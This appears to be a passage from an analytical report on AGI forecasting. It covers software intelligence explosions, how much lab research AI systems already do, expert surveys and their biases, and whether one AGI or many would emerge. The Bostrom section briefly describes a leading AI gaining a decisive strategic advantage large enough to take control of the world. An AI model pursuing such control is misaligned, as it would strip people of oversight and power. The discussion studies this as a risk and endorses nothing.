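| All stages of training, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.10 | 0.70 |

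The last column assumes that researchers don't duplicate one another's work. Growth in research effort is uncertain too. Estimates of staff growth at leading laboratories range from twofold to threefold a year, and outsiders don't know how the companies divide their research spending between people and chips. If total effort had only doubled each year, the middle estimate of r would be 1.6 instead of 1. We therefore can't tell from this evidence which side of the threshold AI research is on.

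Davidson and Houlden tried to account for this uncertainty in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a 2025 simulation that begins when AI has fully automated AI research. They gave progress a 60% chance of accelerating and assumed that software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times as efficient before reaching its limits. In about 60% of their runs, AI made at least three years' worth of progress at the earlier pace within one year, and in about 20% it made at least ten years' worth. These percentages largely reflect the input ranges Davidson and Houlden chose, so they show what follows from reasonable guesses and shouldn't count as independent evidence for a Singularity.

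### Chips for experiments

AI researchers have to train models to find out whether their ideas work, and having more researchers doesn't increase the supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If every idea needs a large test, having a thousand times as many AI researchers may mostly lengthen the wait for chips.

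Whether this breaks the loop depends on how far better thinking can replace experiments. A good researcher may learn as much from one well-chosen experiment as a poor one learns from ten, but even an excellent researcher can learn only so much without experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this in 2025 from how laboratories responded to changes in the relative cost of researchers and compute. In one version of their analysis, labour could replace compute quite easily, but in another, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, it could hardly replace compute at all. They had too little data for either version to be conclusive.

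Eth and Davidson reply in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient too, so the same chips can run more tests as software improves. Davidson and Houlden accordingly hold the compute for experiments constant in their simulation, and progress still accelerates in most runs. This is a good reply if small tests are a reliable guide to large models, because software progress allows more small tests.

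This answer is weaker if the best algorithms are only valuable at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that past gains were concentrated there, and Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show why this matters. Suppose a model's ability equals its training compute T multiplied by either T or the quality of its algorithms A, whichever is smaller. If both are 10, its ability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves its ability at 100 unless training compute also increases. But Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because compute was growing. If it stopped growing, they might look for a different kind.

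A burst of progress could also end because AI improves only part of the process. Suppose two steps in training a model each use half of the compute, and AI reduces one step's share to almost nothing. Training then takes about half as much compute as before, so efficiency has about doubled, but it can't rise much further until the other step improves. Cunningham and colleagues expect such bursts, especially where a program can quickly check whether a change has helped.

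### The length of each cycle

The infinite series for r = 2 also requires the time between improvements to shrink towards zero. Forethought uses "generation time" to mean the time one trip round the loop takes. If the generation time can't fall below a fixed minimum above zero, only a finite number of trips fit into any finite period. Each trip brings a finite gain, however large, so ability can't become infinite in finite time.

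Some loops take only seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting the software that supplies its tools, but that alone probably wouldn't take it very far. Better pretraining takes months, and a new generation of machines for making chips can take decades. If each generation took at least 90 days and doubled efficiency, the yearly gain would be at most about sixteenfold. That is much faster than the recent threefold gain, but still finite. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would set a minimum of this kind for loops that need a new model.

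*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a plausible course for such a process, in which progress starts at the speed of human research, accelerates as AI takes over more of the work, settles at a faster but constant rate, and eventually levels off. Thorstad would then be right that hyperbolic growth doesn't last. But if research settled at ten times its earlier speed, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before. That could meet this report's definition of a Singularity even though the rate of progress stayed finite.

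### What the laboratories reported in 2026

AI systems now do a considerable share of AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures. The company has also reported that it found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress.

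These two findings are compatible. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work overall would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the pace, AI would have to do at least half of the work instantly. In practice, the gain from a 26% share should be smaller, since the work that Claude leads still takes time and needs supervision.

OpenAI announced in the same month that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The term refers to a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed someone to intervene. Such a system can save researchers a lot of time, but Good's argument requires a machine that can also choose what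 to work on and notice when a line of research has failed.

Other company figures are consistent with this. Anthropic says that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also compared its models' choices about what to do next in a research project with those of human researchers. Its Mythos Preview model's choices were better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for its 2025 models. OpenAI says that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally grew a hundredfold in six months. All of these figures are self-reported. Lines of code measure the volume of work and compute measures an input, so neither shows how much faster the models improve.

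Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether the whole loop is strong enough for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress in capabilities would keep speeding up without any more people or chips. In their data, doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If r = 1, doubling research effort doubles software efficiency and so adds those 4.5 points. To sustain the loop, the more capable model must then at least double research effort again, which means research productivity must rise by about 15% for every point on the index.

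They compare this threshold with recent progress. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The real figure is probably lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimate the gain, and engineers' work is only part of what research needs.

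We have good reason to distrust estimates of this kind. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would be only 2% to 4% per point. Those figures are also self-reported, and the respondents may not resemble the staff of an AI laboratory.

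The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. If the efficiency of all stages of training improves tenfold a year, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7%. Anthropic's fourfold figure would then be just above the threshold, but the METR survey's figures would still be below it. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The feedback also seems to be getting stronger, so an average over 16 points may understate the effect of the latest models.

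Waiting for visible acceleration might not settle the question in time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for diseases, to describe whether each improvement leads to more or less improvement in the next cycle. As with an epidemic, the number can rise above 1 before the growth becomes obvious. Fast progress can also come from more chips and staff while the number stays below 1. The most useful figures would therefore be ones companies mostly keep private, such as how they divide their research spending and how much AI contributed to each technical advance.

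### Weak links in the economy

A Singularity across all technology would need more than faster AI research. Most goods and services depend on many kinds of work, and the slowest of them limits the rest. Suppose a product takes 100 hours of work, and AI makes 90 of them instant but can't help with the other ten. The same workers can now make ten times as much, and no improvement in the automated part can raise this further. If AI took over 99 of the hours, the limit would be a hundred times as much. Economists call the remaining tasks weak links.

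The effect also shows up in prices. American farms became far more productive over the past century, but food got cheaper and people spent their extra income on other things. Farming now accounts for only about 1% of the country's output, so another doubling of its productivity would add little to the total. If AI made legal drafting and accounting almost free, economic growth would likewise depend more and more on construction, nursing and other work AI couldn't do.

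The tenfold limit still leaves room for very fast growth. An economy that grew tenfold in ten years would grow by about 26% a year, compared with roughly 3% for the world today. If the same change took a century, it would add only 2.3% a year. The speed depends on how quickly firms put AI to use, because the limit only restricts how far growth can go before someone automates the remaining tasks.

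### Slow adoption

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect adoption to be slow. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They separate progress in AI methods from the later stages of developing useful products, deciding to adopt them and changing organisations to benefit from them. These later stages depend on how quickly people and institutions can change, so a better model doesn't immediately improve hospitals, for example.

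Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can cause serious harm. One of their examples is a program from the company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors far too many false alarms. After failures like this, hospitals and regulators reasonably ask for trials, which take time however capable the program is.

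The evidence so far mostly supports them. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. But these answers concern systems well short of AGI. A system that could do most cognitive work might also do much of the reorganising, including writing new software, training staff and preparing evidence for regulators.

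Slow adoption by hospitals also does little to slow AI research, since only a few laboratories need to adopt the latest model to keep the research loop running. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. Software, mathematics and other fields with easily checked answers would advance quickly, while messier work would change slowly. In that case, Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the economy while Kirk-Giannini and Davidson are right about AI research, at least for a while.

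### The case for explosive growth

Some economists expect AI eventually to produce explosive economic growth, often defined as about 30% a year, which would double output in less than three years. Their argument starts from human history. Forethought cites Michael Kremer's finding that over the past million years the growth rate was roughly proportional to the number of people. More people had more ideas, which improved technology, and better technology fed more people, who had still more ideas. This feedback loop weakened when people in richer countries began to have fewer children.

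AGI could restore the loop, because a company can turn profits into more AI workers much faster than a society can raise more people. In an ordinary economy, adding machines without adding workers brings ever smaller gains. If machines can do the work, a firm can add machines and workers together. Some of the new AI workers would also do research, so technology would improve as their numbers grew.

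These economists also have an answer to weak links. When AI makes nine tenths of a job cheap, the remaining tenth becomes the most expensive part, and anyone who automates it can make a great deal of money. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about the cognitive tasks that still need people. This incentive can't remove every obstacle, because some tasks are physically slow, the law reserves others for people, and patients may prefer a human nurse.

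Economic growth could also help a research loop that is too weak to sustain itself. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which produce more capable AI. In Cunningham and colleagues' model of this case, growth accelerates if the strengths of the different loops add up to more than 1. Their rough figures of 9% and 15% put the research loop at about 0.6. Loops that run through revenue would have to supply the remaining 0.4, and nobody has a good estimate of their strength. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors still provide most of the money they spend.

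The economic loops would also take longer than software changes, because companies must build data centres and power plants, and opposition can stop them. The Economist reported that local resistance led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If AGI leads to explosive growth, the acceleration will therefore probably begin in AI research and reach the wider economy later, perhaps by years.

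## What do expert surveys and forecasts say?

Nobody can yet measure how strong these feedback loops are or how far today's systems are from AGI, so governments and journalists often ask experts instead. The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that has run four since 2016. The group contacts everyone it can find who has recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, about 20,000 people in each of the last two rounds. It asks them when machines will reach high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and full automation of labour, which covers every occupation.

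| Survey taken | Researchers | Even chance of HLMI | Years away | Even chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

AI Impacts published the newest large survey in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024, before GPT-5 was released. The figures here come from a Hungarian press account of the survey, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

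In the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts asked some people for the years by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and asked others for its chance of existing within fixed numbers of years. AI Impacts then fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves of 1,714 people. The averaged curve, which doesn't represent a typical respondent's answers, reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, so even the combined forecast is very uncertain.

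Respondents also had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so their dates don't account for events such as a war over Taiwan. Every fitted curve eventually rises to 100%, so the combined forecast can't show how many researchers doubt that HLMI will ever exist.

### How much the wording matters

Survey respondents predict later dates for HLMI when asked for the chance that it arrives within a fixed number of years than when asked for the year in which that chance reaches a fixed level. Both questions should produce the same probability curve. But someone who names 2045 as the year when the chance reaches 50% might, when asked for the chance of HLMI by 2045, say only 35%. Sarma and colleagues report that such differences in framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years, about as much as estimates changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

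The gap between HLMI and full automation is far larger, at 69 years in the 2023 survey and 56 in the latest one. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether respondents really expect machines that do everything better than people to exist for several generations before they can take over every job, including AI research. The full-automation date has also changed much more between surveys. It moved almost three decades later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023. Researchers' considered views are unlikely to have changed that much, so many of them were probably guessing.

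A consistent respondent would give two dates close together, but we can't tell from the surveys which date should move. Anyone who quotes 2042 as the view of AI researchers should therefore also mention 2098, which sceptics can fairly say is just as much a part of the evidence.

Small probabilities are even more sensitive to wording. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute found that people put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when they answered in percentages, but at a median of about 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X". Likewise, a survey answer that gives a 5% chance of AGI never arriving may mean little more than "unlikely".

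### Doubts about the method

Sceptics often cite a 2025 poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The poll covered 475 people, most of them at universities. The 76% figure doesn't show when respondents expected AGI, or whether they expected it at all.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a smaller survey on the same points, in which the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers online in October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. Just over half (52.4%) thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. But 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and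 19.4% expected it in three to five. Only four people (3.9%) thought nobody could build it.

The first group and the next three add up to more than 100%, so at least 19 of the 103 researchers must have said both that AGI needed a breakthrough and that it was already here or would arrive within five years. Researchers who doubt present methods therefore don't necessarily expect a long wait, though some of those who gave both answers may have thought the breakthrough had already happened.

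We can't tell whether the share who say "never" is really 4% or 10%, because the sample is too small and it's unclear how Cybernews selected the researchers. Cybernews also asked them about AI systems that help to create better versions of themselves with little human involvement. About a quarter of respondents thought such systems already existed, and 2.9% thought they never would. We can't infer from these answers how many expect a Singularity, which would also require the improvements to speed up.

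### From "not this century" to "never"

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, along with superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting competitions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the round held in April and May 2026. The panel estimated the chance that more than half of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it would.

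The Institute set a demanding standard for AGI. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It may cost up to five times as much as human labour. A system that could do every office job except one would fail, even though it would easily do most economically valuable cognitive work.

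The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100 and, if it happened, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. The experts' figures imply a 40% chance of agreement by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and a 20% chance of none this century. If agreement does happen, the experts put a 25% chance on it coming by 2039 and 75% by 2065, which makes the overall chances 20% and 60%.

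These results are only illustrative, because the median probability and the median year may come from different people. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI this century at 95%, 80% and 30%, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives this century, at 50%, 20% and 90%. Multiplying the medians, 80% and 50%, gives 40%. But the experts' own chances of AGI by 2050 are 47.5%, 16% and 27%, so the median is 27%. If the second and third experts swapped their views about timing, the two medians would stay the same, but the median chance of AGI by 2050 would rise to 47.5%.

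The remaining 20% covers the possibility that AGI is impossible, but also AGI after 2100, a permanent ban, a catastrophe that ends AI research, and a future in which AI does nearly all cognitive work but the panel can't agree that it meets the definition. The median expert's probability that AGI is impossible should therefore be well below 20%. That is still high enough to take seriously, but it gives little support to anyone confident that AGI will never come.

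Medians also don't show how uncertain the experts are. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if the experts agreed.

### Forecasts that moved both ways

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts submitted by the public, has a long-running question about when the first general AI system will arrive. The system must pass a demanding conversation test, score well on tests of knowledge and programming, and control a robot that assembles a model car. In 2020 the median forecast was 2062, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). By 2025 it had fallen to about five years away. In late July 2026, Metaculus showed October 2032, which is later than the 2025 forecasts even though AI had improved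 quickly in between. The robot requirement may partly explain the later date, since progress in mathematics and programming does little to help a robot assemble a model car.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has also moved its forecasts both later and earlier. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI surpasses the best human programmers early in 2027. In December 2025 the group released a new model that put the automation of coding roughly three years later than its old model. In April 2026 Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo moved their own forecasts more than a year earlier, partly because METR's time horizon was doubling faster than they had assumed. The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved those forecasts slightly earlier again.

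The group forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", which it defines as AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using it. This isn't AGI, because the company might still need people for everything else. The original version of the model used METR's time horizons to estimate the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder, so doubts about those measurements, including the tidiness of the tasks, also applied to that estimate.

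Forecasters should change their minds when they learn something, so frequent revision isn't a fault in itself. But if they can predict which way their next revision will go, they should make it now. The long run of revisions towards earlier dates suggests that forecasters reacted too slowly to progress in AI. The dates may not keep moving earlier, though, as the recent changes at Metaculus show.

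### Multiplying many steps

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, a 2023 forecast by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, is far more sceptical than any of these. They listed ten conditions that would have to be met by 2043, estimated the probability of each and multiplied the estimates.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms for AGI | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
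| Running it costs less than $25 for the equivalent of an hour of human work | 16% |
| Companies build good, cheap robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity expands enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Caution after harm from AI doesn't derail it | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| A pandemic doesn't derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% |

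The product is 0.4%. Their method has an advantage over a survey because it shows which assumptions produce the answer. People who imagine a story in detail also tend to forget that every extra detail makes it less likely, and the method corrects this common mistake.

But several of the steps are unnecessary if AGI only has to be able to do most cognitive work. Such a system wouldn't need robots, and it could exist while it was still expensive and before there were enough chips to use it everywhere. Without those three steps, the remaining probabilities multiply to about 9%. AGI might not need to learn faster than people either, because a company could copy what one system had learned to all the others. Dropping that step as well gives about 23%. These figures are rough because the other probabilities might change too, but they show that most of the difference comes from the definition.

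The steps are also correlated. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders meant each probability to be conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, which makes it correct to multiply them, but such probabilities are difficult to estimate. If researchers had already invented AGI algorithms that learn quickly, companies would have a strong reason to make them cheap and build more chips, so the chances of the later steps should be much higher than they look today. A forecaster who is a little too pessimistic at every step ends up far too pessimistic overall. Ten steps at 60% each give a product of 0.6%, while ten at 90% give 35%.

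The statistician Nate Silver had this problem in 2015. He divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each and arrived at about 2%. Trump won. One bad result doesn't discredit the method, but the flat 50% ignored that success in the early stages was evidence that Trump would do well in the later ones.

The five possible derailments are the most persuasive part of the estimate. On their own, they leave only a 38% chance of avoiding all five before 2043, and surveys that assume undisrupted science leave most of them out. But a war or depression that ruled out AGI by 2043 could still leave it likely by 2070, so the argument supports a late arrival much better than it supports the view that AGI will never arrive.

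### Who answers the surveys

Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took the 2023 survey, and about 10% responded to the latest one. A reader commenting under Grace (2024), in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objects that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey. A similar bias could affect the forecast dates for AGI if people who think AGI is a fantasy don't want to spend 15 minutes answering questions about it.

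Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts also paid people to take part, and about 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. Large surveys usually get low response rates, and an analysis of 199 of them suggests that about 10% is normal with an invitation list this long. Grace also compared respondents with non-respondents. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond and expected HLMI earlier, so correcting for that would move the forecast date earlier.

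These are good answers to the criticism that the survey is badly run, but they can't rule out bias in the predicted dates. Most of Grace's checks concern opinions about risk, and researchers of the same age, sex and background may still disagree about AGI. Grace says the forecasts should be treated as rough estimates.

The surveys are probably also biased in the other direction. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are likely to be underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to find participants. Heads of such companies tend to give much earlier dates, and Sarma and colleagues mention some who expect AGI within one to four years. They have seen unreleased systems, but they also need to persuade investors. Leaving them out may make a survey less informed but also less affected by self-interest.

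### The record so far

Forecasts of AGI have a poor record. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of human-level AI, some from the 1950s. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The predictions differed little between experts and non-experts, or between those that had already failed and those whose dates had not yet passed.

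The recent surveys fall into the same range. Respondents expected HLMI in 24 years in the 2023 survey and in 18 years in the next, and the Institute's median year for AGI is 24 years away. A doubter can reasonably suspect that people say "about twenty years" when they expect something in their lifetime but have no idea how to build it.

If forecasters always put AGI twenty years away, their predicted date would move one year later every year. In the AI Impacts surveys, it instead moved 19 years earlier in eight years. The forecasters may still be wrong, but they seem to be responding to real progress. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds that every group of forecasters it reviewed had shortened its estimates in recent years, though none is especially reliable.

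Forecasters have recently underestimated what AI would do in the short term. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach on METR's tasks by the end of the year. The best result was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert also didn't expect a horizon of eight hours before 2030. If the horizon kept doubling about every four months, it would reach eight hours before the end of 2026, although METR's present tasks can't measure such long horizons reliably. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating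 progress.

Forecasts that turn out too cautious weaken the claim that experts are caught up in hype, but they don't show that the early dates for AGI are right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups forecast 2025 developments about equally well. Those who expected HLMI later did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Lifland's median date for AGI was then around 2031, while Ege Erdil has argued that it is decades away. They could therefore agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about how soon a system with those scores could do most people's jobs.

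## Why might there be many AGI systems rather than one?

Most forecasts are about when the first AGI will arrive, but preparing for it also requires knowing how many such systems there will be. If one is far ahead of the rest, the main question is who controls it. If many have similar abilities, they will compete and trade with one another, and the outcome will depend on how they interact as well as on what each one is like.

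### Two expectations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn that superhuman AI could be catastrophic, expects one system to pull ahead. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he argued that an AI able to improve its own design might go from below human ability to far above it within weeks or even hours, inside a single project. He based this partly on the fact that a human brain is only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout, yet people can do vastly more. He reasoned that a small change in an AI's design might produce a similarly large gain in ability.

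Hanson replied that progress mostly consists of many small innovations by many people. No project makes more than a small share of them, so one that relied only on its own innovations would soon fall behind. He also read the biological evidence differently, arguing that humans overtook other apes largely because they could copy one another's discoveries. He expected AI systems to improve together, as firms in an economy do.

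In 2019 the engineer K. Eric Drexler described another scenario with many AI systems, called Comprehensive AI Services. Each service does a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and stops when the job ends. AI research also consists of such jobs, so services could improve AI technology without any single system rewriting itself. Together they could do everything a general AI might do, including creating new services. Developers have since built general-purpose models and turned them into agents that work on long tasks, so Drexler's forecast looks only partly right so far.

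### How long a lead lasts

The two sides disagree mainly about how long self-improvement would take compared with the leader's head start. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this comparison in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If the transition to superhuman ability takes days and the runner-up is months behind, the leader finishes before anyone else starts. It might then have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of the world. If the transition takes years, several projects go through it at the same time and can copy one another's methods, hire one another's staff or steal one another's models. In past races, the runner-up was often months or years behind. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and the United States launched a satellite four months after the Soviet Union.

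Even a milder acceleration could turn a small lead into a large one. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company four months behind has a little under half as much as the leader. If the leader then reaches a point where AI research goes ten times as fast, it makes 40 months' worth of progress at the old pace before the follower reaches the same point four months later. The leader then has about 2,000 times as much effective compute as the follower, whose systems might be far less capable even though it is still only four months behind.

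### How close together the developers are

Epoch's Capabilities Index provides some evidence on how long recent leads have lasted. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top position has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with the median model keeping it for about seven weeks. GPT-4 had held it for about a year. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. These figures count models rather than companies, so they somewhat overstate the competition between companies. For example, Epoch AI's list of record holders shows o1 replacing o1-mini and o3-pro replacing o3, and all four are OpenAI models.

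By late May 2026, the best models from four American companies had very similar scores:

| Developer | Best-scoring model | Score | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 155.8–167.5 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 154.4–164.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 153.1–164.1 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 151.5–163.7 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |

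The first four are about four points apart, or less than four months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. Their ranges overlap so much that the order could easily be different. But the index can only include models that outsiders can test, so a company's private lead may be longer than its public one. For example, Anthropic's partners were using Claude Mythos Preview to find software bugs before its public release.

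Kimi K2.6 is an open-weight model, meaning its developer has published the parameters. Anyone with suitable chips can run it, retrain it and give it new aims, and the developer can't recall it. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, slightly more than its previous estimate of three months.

The true lag of open-weight models is probably longer. Epoch also puts the gap at 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the same rate. On a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months. *How far behind are open models*, which compares public benchmarks with private ones, suggests the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But even a lag of eight months would mean that thousands of organisations could run their own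 AGI within a year of the first one, provided someone still published the parameters and progress didn't accelerate.

### Copies and specialists

Cost is another reason to expect many systems, besides competition between developers. Training a leading model is extremely expensive, but copying the finished file costs almost nothing, and running it gets cheaper every year. Genewein and colleagues cite two estimates of how fast the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen since 2023, one of five- to tenfold a year and another of thirteenfold. At the higher rate, a job that costs $100 today would cost less than $8 next year. A developer therefore has good reason to sell its model to as many customers as possible, and each customer gives its copies different instructions, so a buyer and a seller could use the same model to bargain against each other.

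Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that a leading model is too expensive for the great majority of tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. The researchers expect a market of specialised agents, with programs called routers sending each task to a suitable one.

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, try to prove mathematically that specialists are better as well as cheaper. Suppose a model has one adjustable number, the ideal value is 0 for one task and 1 for another, and the error is the squared distance from the ideal. A single model serving both tasks equally will settle on 0.5, with an error of 0.25 on each, while two specialists would have no error.

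A large model has billions of adjustable numbers, however, and can use different ones for different tasks. Liao and colleagues also compare how fast errors shrink as the number of training examples N grows. Ignoring constant factors, their formulas are

single model: N^(−1/D)  routed specialists: K · N^(−1/d),

where K is the number of specialists, D is the number of dimensions of the whole problem and d is the number for the hardest single task. With D = 20, d = 5 and K = 10, ten billion examples give an error of 0.32 for the single model and 0.10 for the specialists. With only a million examples, the single model does better, at 0.50 against 0.63.

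The comparison favours the specialists because it assumes that tasks separate cleanly, the router makes no mistakes and the single model finds none of the structure the specialists rely on. Real networks do find such structure, which is largely why one language model can write both poems and software. The argument from cost is therefore much stronger than the mathematical one, but the cost advantage may also shrink. Genewein and colleagues observe that today's "specialists" are often one general model with different instructions, and that groups of them gain mostly by working in parallel.

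### A network with general ability

Tomašev and colleagues extend the idea of specialists with their patchwork AGI hypothesis, which is that general ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They start from the fact that current models are better at some tasks than others. Developers widen these differences by giving each agent its own tools and procedures. An agent set up for legal research, for example, may get better at that and worse at other tasks.

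These agents then need a way to find one another and exchange work. Companies have already published standards for this, including Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent, which connects agents to each other. With these, an agent that can't do part of a job can pass it to one that can, or pay for the missing skill. As more agents join, the network covers more kinds of work and may eventually be able to do most of what people do.

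Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the division of labour with a financial report. Agent A coordinates the job and asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and Agent A combines the results into a summary. None of the four could have produced the report alone. However, a developer could give one agent all of these tools, so the example shows how abilities combine but doesn't prove that the job requires several agents.

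The change could be gradual, or it could be sudden if someone introduced a much better coordinating program. It also depends on cost, because the network will stay sparse if connecting agents from different companies remains expensive and unreliable. The network might also include people. Tomašev and colleagues would still call it a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and hired humans only for narrow or physical tasks.

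Nobody would announce the arrival of such a system, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, in enough fields to count as general. Observers could track the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete and how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities. They could also look for clusters of agents that keep exchanging large amounts of information, since most of the problem-solving might happen there.

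A fair test must also give the best single member the same tools and budget as the whole network. Suppose that member can do 40% of economically valuable cognitive work as well as people can, and the network can do 60%. The network would count as AGI under the definition used here, but its best member would not. If the member also reached 60% with the extra tools and budget, the general ability would belong to that agent, and there would be no patchwork.

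### When several agents do better than one

The hypothesis requires groups of agents to do things that single agents can't, and so far they have done so only on some kinds of task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Depending on the group, the agents worked separately, debated with one another, reported to a coordinator, or reported to a coordinator and also talked directly to each other. Every arrangement had the same tools and about the same total computing budget.

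| Task | Success of one agent | Success of the best kind of group | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% |
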